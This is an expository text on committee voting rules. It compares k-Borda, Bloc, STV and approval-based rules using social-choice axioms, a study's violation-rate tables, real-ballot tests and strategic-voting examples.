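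Fixed majority requires that if more than half the voters rank the same k candidates above everyone else, those candidates win. Bloc satisfies this criterion because each of those k candidates gets a point from more than half the ballots, and no other candidate can.

Committee monotonicity requires that no member lose their place when a seat is added. Bloc can violate it because each ballot gives a point to each of its top k candidates, where k is the number of seats. On the ballots ABC, BCA, ACB and CBA, Bloc elects A to a single seat, but B and C to two. Elkind and colleagues prove that the rules with this property are exactly those that rank all the candidates and elect the top k. The property is essential for a shortlist, since it would be odd to drop a candidate because there is time for one more interview.

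Committee monotonicity is much less attractive for a council. Elkind and colleagues credit Duncan Black with observing that a centrist is the natural choice for one seat, but a moderate from each side may represent the voters better if there are two. A committee-monotonic rule that elects the centrist to a single seat must keep the centrist when a second seat is added.

k-Borda satisfies reinforcement for the same reason as the Borda count: the scores of two electorates add up. *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* (2016) extends Young's theorem on scoring rules to committees. It characterises the rules that score a committee by its members' positions on each ballot, a class that includes both k-Borda and Bloc. The axioms are anonymity, neutrality, continuity, a version of reinforcement and a requirement that a committee with better positions on every ballot rank at least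 as high.

The Borda count's weakness to clones also carries over to committee elections. Suppose only A, B and Z run for three seats, so all of them win. The majority then nominates C, and six voters rank the candidates ABCZ while four rank them ZCBA. A has 18 points, B 16, C 14 and Z 12, so the majority takes every seat even though 40 percent of the voters rank Z first. STV still elects Z. The minority may not win the seat back by nominating X and Y, because if the majority ranks both of them above Z, the ballots match the ten-voter profile above.

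### Counting violations over 13 axioms

In *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025) measured how often committee rules violate 13 axioms. Seven concern popular candidates. A Condorcet committee must win, and a committee that loses every Condorcet comparison must not. A majority's first choice must have a seat, and a majority's last choice must not. The committee must also satisfy strong unanimity, fixed majority and a version of the Pareto principle. The other six concern representation: solid coalitions, Dummett's condition, local stability, justified representation, extended justified representation and the core. Dummett's condition entitles ℓn/k voters who all put the same ℓ candidates on top to all ℓ of them. Extended justified representation and the core strengthen justified representation by entitling larger groups to more members.

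For a rule F, a set of axioms and a set of profiles, the violation rate is

(1 / (number of axioms × number of profiles)) × the sum of A(P, F(P)) over all axioms A and profiles P,

where A(P, F(P)) is 1 if the committee F elects on profile P violates axiom A, and 0 otherwise. In the ten-voter profile, k-Borda's committee ABC violates all six representation axioms and none of the others, for a rate of 6/13, or 46 percent. STV's committee ABZ has a rate of 3/13, or 23 percent. It violates the Condorcet and fixed majority axioms, and it includes Z, whom six of the ten voters rank last.

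Caiata and colleagues used elections with 50 voters, five to seven candidates and every committee size from one seat to one fewer than the number of candidates. They drew profiles from 16 distributions, including IC, IAC, the Mallows and urn models, two models that place voters and candidates on a line, and eight spatial models. They tested the rules on 25,000 profiles for each combination of distribution, number of candidates and committee size. They also checked every possible committee to find the fewest violations any rule could achieve.

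These are the violation rates with seven candidates, in percent:

| Rule | Mean of 13 axioms | Condorcet committee | Dummett's condition | Solid coalitions | Local stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest possible violations | 0.9 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 5.9 |
| Learned rule | 1.7 | 1.5 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| k-Borda | 2.1 | 12.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| Bloc | 3.9 | 25.4 | 8.0 | 6.1 | 10.6 |
| Proportional approval | 4.3 | 30.8 | 8.8 | 6.8 | 9.1 |
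| STV | 4.8 | 44.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Equal shares | 4.9 | 35.1 | 9.6 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| Random committee | 23.7 | 84.5 | 32.6 | 25.2 | 41.9 |

k-Borda has the lowest mean of all the existing rules in the study, and it also came first with five and six candidates. Its worst axiom is the Condorcet one, which it violates in 12.5 percent of profiles, but every other existing rule violates that axiom at least twice as often.

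The learned rule is a set of 20 neural networks. They learned to reproduce the committees with the fewest axiom violations, whereas Hornischer and Terzopoulou's single-winner rule learned from penalties for violating axioms. Each network takes as input who wins each one-to-one contest, by how many votes, and how often each candidate appears in each position. Caiata and colleagues also trained a version on only six axioms, chosen because they imply the other seven. It did worse than k-Borda, with a mean of 3.8 percent, and worse than the first version even on those six.

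These rates are shares of all profiles, including those to which an axiom doesn't apply. This makes little difference for the Condorcet axiom. Committees chosen to violate as many axioms as possible violated the Condorcet axiom in 91.9 percent of profiles, so it must apply in at least that many. k-Borda therefore violates it in at most 13.6 percent of the profiles to which it applies. For Dummett's condition, the same calculation gives a limit of 7.9 percent, compared with 4.4 percent of all profiles.

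### What drives the averages

k-Borda violates eight of the 13 axioms in at most 0.4 percent of profiles each, so they hardly affect its mean violation rate. Some are easy to satisfy by accident, since even a random committee provides justified representation 95 percent of the time. The Condorcet axiom, Dummett's condition, solid coalitions and local stability account for about 93 percent of k-Borda's violations.

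Recalculating the means from the published rates shows how much the ranking depends on the choice of axioms:

| Mean violation rate, percent | All 13 axioms | Without the Condorcet axiom | Without the Condorcet and Pareto axioms | Six representation axioms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rule | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| k-Borda | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Bloc | 3.9 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| Proportional approval | 4.3 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
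| STV | 4.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 | under 0.1 |

If the Condorcet axiom is left out of the comparison, k-Borda does better than the learned rule, whose whole advantage came from that axiom. STV does better than k-Borda if the Pareto axiom is left out too. Leaving it out is reasonable when judging STV, because the axiom compares committees by how many of each voter's top k choices they contain, a number STV does not use.

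The axioms also overlap. Electing the Condorcet committee implies fixed majority, which implies strong unanimity. Dummett's condition implies solid coalitions, and the core implies extended justified representation, which implies justified representation. The rate can therefore count a single failure several times, as it does in the ten-voter profile, where one missing seat for the minority produces six violations. This is probably why the committees with the fewest violations differ from the Condorcet committee more often than the learned rule's committees do, since giving up one or two majority axioms can make it possible to satisfy several representation axioms.

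The results also depend on which version of Condorcet's principle the study tests. *Bloc Voting on Single Peaked Preferences* (2026) discusses a weaker version, the Condorcet set, which requires only that for each candidate outside the committee, a majority prefer some member to that candidate. Any committee that includes a Condorcet winner meets this requirement, so STV's committee in the ten-voter profile passes. STV would probably fail this version much less often than 44.2 percent of the time, which would lower its mean.

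### Rules the study leaves out

Caiata and colleagues did not test any rule that always elects a Condorcet committee when there is one, so we can't tell from their results whether k-Borda does better than Condorcet methods. One such rule is a committee version of Copeland's rule, which elects the k candidates who win the most one-to-one contests. If there is a Condorcet committee, each member beats at least the m − k candidates outside it, while each outsider can beat at most the m − k − 1 other outsiders, so the members have the most wins. This rule is also committee-monotonic, because it takes the top k from a ranking.

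If a rule of this kind did as well as k-Borda on the other 12 axioms, its mean would be about 1.2 percent, lower than the learned rule's. But it might do worse on representation, which these data can't settle. *A Comparison of Sequential Ranked-Choice Voting and Single Transferable Vote* (2023) offers a hint. On the ballots from 1,070 Scottish council elections, filling the seats one at a time by instant runoff almost always produced the Condorcet committee, but STV often did not.

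The study doesn't test approval voting fairly either, because it assumes that every voter approves exactly their top k candidates. With one seat, Bloc and proportional approval voting are therefore both plurality, and with six seats and seven candidates, Bloc scores candidates as anti-plurality does. Under this assumption, approval ballots also don't distinguish a voter's first choice from their kth, while the rankings used by k-Borda do. It is therefore unsurprising that proportional approval voting violates solid coalitions, an axiom about first choices, more than twice as often as k-Borda.

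Caiata and colleagues conclude that rules that select individually popular candidates generally violate representation axioms less often than rules designed for representation. This holds when k-Borda is compared with the approval-based rules, but STV is a clear exception. It never violated solid coalitions or Dummett's condition, and it violated local stability in only one profile in a thousand.

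All 13 axioms are intraprofile, meaning that each applies to a single set of ballots, so the study leaves out reinforcement, which k-Borda satisfies and STV violates, and independence of clones, which k-Borda violates. Adding either could change the ranking of the rules.

### Real ballots and other point scales

Caiata and colleagues also tested the rules on 56 complete profiles from PrefLib, an online library of real preference data. These are the mean violation rates, in percent:

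| Rule | 5 candidates | 6 candidates | 7 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest possible violations | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| k-Borda | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| STV | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Bloc | 3.8 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Proportional approval | 4.4 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Learned rule | 8.1 | 11.7 | 10.2 |
| Random committee | 25.5 | 19.2 | 30.3 |

The learned rule does three to five times worse than k-Borda here. It was trained on a mixture of the random distributions, and evidently does well only on similar electorates. k-Borda requires no training, and its rates are only slightly higher than in the simulations.

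STV narrowly overtakes k-Borda with six and seven candidates. With seven candidates, the two rules differ by about five out of 1,716 checks (22 profiles × six committee sizes × 13 axioms). k-Borda's violation rate for Dummett's condition is more worrying, since it rises to 12.1 percent with seven candidates, compared with 4.4 percent in the simulations.

Because k-Borda did so well, Caiata and colleagues looked for an even better set of points. A program started from Borda's scale and made random changes over 1,000 steps, tending to keep those that reduced violations on 2,000 simulated profiles with seven candidates. They then tested the result on 25,000 other profiles. With three seats, the best scale the program found gives 1, 0.77, 0.71, 0.24, 0.16, 0.08 and 0 points, while the Borda count gives 1, 0.83, 0.67, 0.5, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.

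| Seats | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Borda, percent | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Optimised scale, percent | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

Caiata and colleagues see a common pattern in which the points drop sharply after the kth place, as they do under Bloc. The scales for three and four seats fit this pattern well, but with five seats the largest drop comes after first place, from 1 to 0.50.

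The improvement is at most 0.6 percentage points, and it has drawbacks that the 13 axioms don't measure. A scale that changes with the number of seats can violate committee monotonicity, as Bloc does. With one seat, any scale other than Borda's can elect a Condorcet loser. The search was short, so better scales may exist, but these results suggest that Borda's points are close to the best a scoring rule can do by this measure.

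### Why a low average is no substitute for a guarantee

The mean violation rate of 2.1 percent is an average over many different electorates, but a town has much the same electorate at every election. The k-Borda rule works well in towns without a lasting division, but if a town's voters resemble those in the ten-voter profile, the same 40 percent will go without a seat every time. The violation rate for that town is 46 percent.

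A guarantee also holds when parties adapt to the rule. The simulations take the list of candidates as given, but under k-Borda a majority party has good reason to nominate enough candidates to fill every seat. Under STV, a candidate with enough first places wins a seat no matter how many candidates the majority nominates.

A guarantee of representation may be weak in practice, though. *Proportionality in Practice* (2025) examined 1,070 Scottish council elections and found that proportionality for solid coalitions, the family of axioms that includes Dummett's condition, rules out few of the possible committees. A party's supporters count as a solid coalition only if they all rank the same candidates on top. Many Scottish voters split their ballots between parties, and 58 percent of ballots rank fewer candidates than there are seats. A rule can therefore satisfy the axiom in most real elections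 while doing little to ensure representation.

The guarantee also has drawbacks. With seven candidates, STV failed to elect the Condorcet committee in 44.2 percent of the simulated profiles, and in 3.7 percent it elected someone whom at least half the voters ranked last. Aziz and colleagues therefore recommend Condorcet committees for shortlists and local stability for bodies that should represent the voters. By the same reasoning, k-Borda works well for choosing finalists but is risky for electing a council.

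A voting rule can protect minorities and still be committee monotone, meaning that a shortlist can be extended without dropping anyone. Aziz, Lederer and colleagues (2024), in *Committee Monotonicity and Proportional Representation for Ranked Preferences*, constructed the first known rule that satisfies both committee monotonicity and Dummett's condition.

### Strategic voting for committees

Lieberman and Jones study six axioms about strategic voting for committees. Later-no-harm requires that changing the lower part of a ballot never makes a higher-ranked candidate lose a seat, and later-no-help requires that it never makes one win a seat. Each has two versions, one for adding candidates to the end of a short ballot and one for reordering those already on it. The favourite betrayal axiom requires that voters never gain by swapping their favourite with another candidate. The last axiom,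 no skipped payment, mainly distinguishes variants of STV, and Lieberman and Jones concede that it fits k-Borda poorly.

k-Borda violates both reordering axioms and favourite betrayal. Which of the other two it violates depends on how it scores short ballots. Suppose five voters fill two seats from five candidates with the ballots ABC, ABC, BD, CBE and CA. If unranked candidates get no points, B has 13, C 12 and A 11. One of the ABC voters can then elect A and B by leaving C off the ballot, which reduces C's score to 10.

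Scoring unranked candidates as if they were next on the ballot removes this incentive but gives voters a reason to rank more candidates. With the ballots AB, ABEDC, BEADC and ECBDA, B has 12 points, E 11 and A 10, so B and E win the two seats. If the first voter extends the ballot to ABCDE, E drops to 9 and A takes the second seat. Lieberman and Jones think the first method suits electorates who know only some of the candidates, because voters will often submit honest short ballots and shouldn't lose out to those who pad theirs. They think the second suits experts, who can rank everyone and shouldn't harm their favourites by doing so.

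STV satisfies all four later-no-harm and later-no-help axioms, because a ballot moves on to a lower choice only after every higher choice has been elected or eliminated. Like every other rule in the study, it violates favourite betrayal. Lieberman and Jones establish whether a rule satisfies each axiom, but not how often each strategy would succeed or backfire.

Burying can give a seat to a minority that k-Borda would otherwise exclude. In the ten-voter profile, where A, B and C win, two of the four ZYXCBA voters can report ZYXBAC. C then drops from 26 points to 22, and X wins the third seat with 24. If all six majority voters retaliate by moving X to the bottom, Y wins that seat instead with 28.
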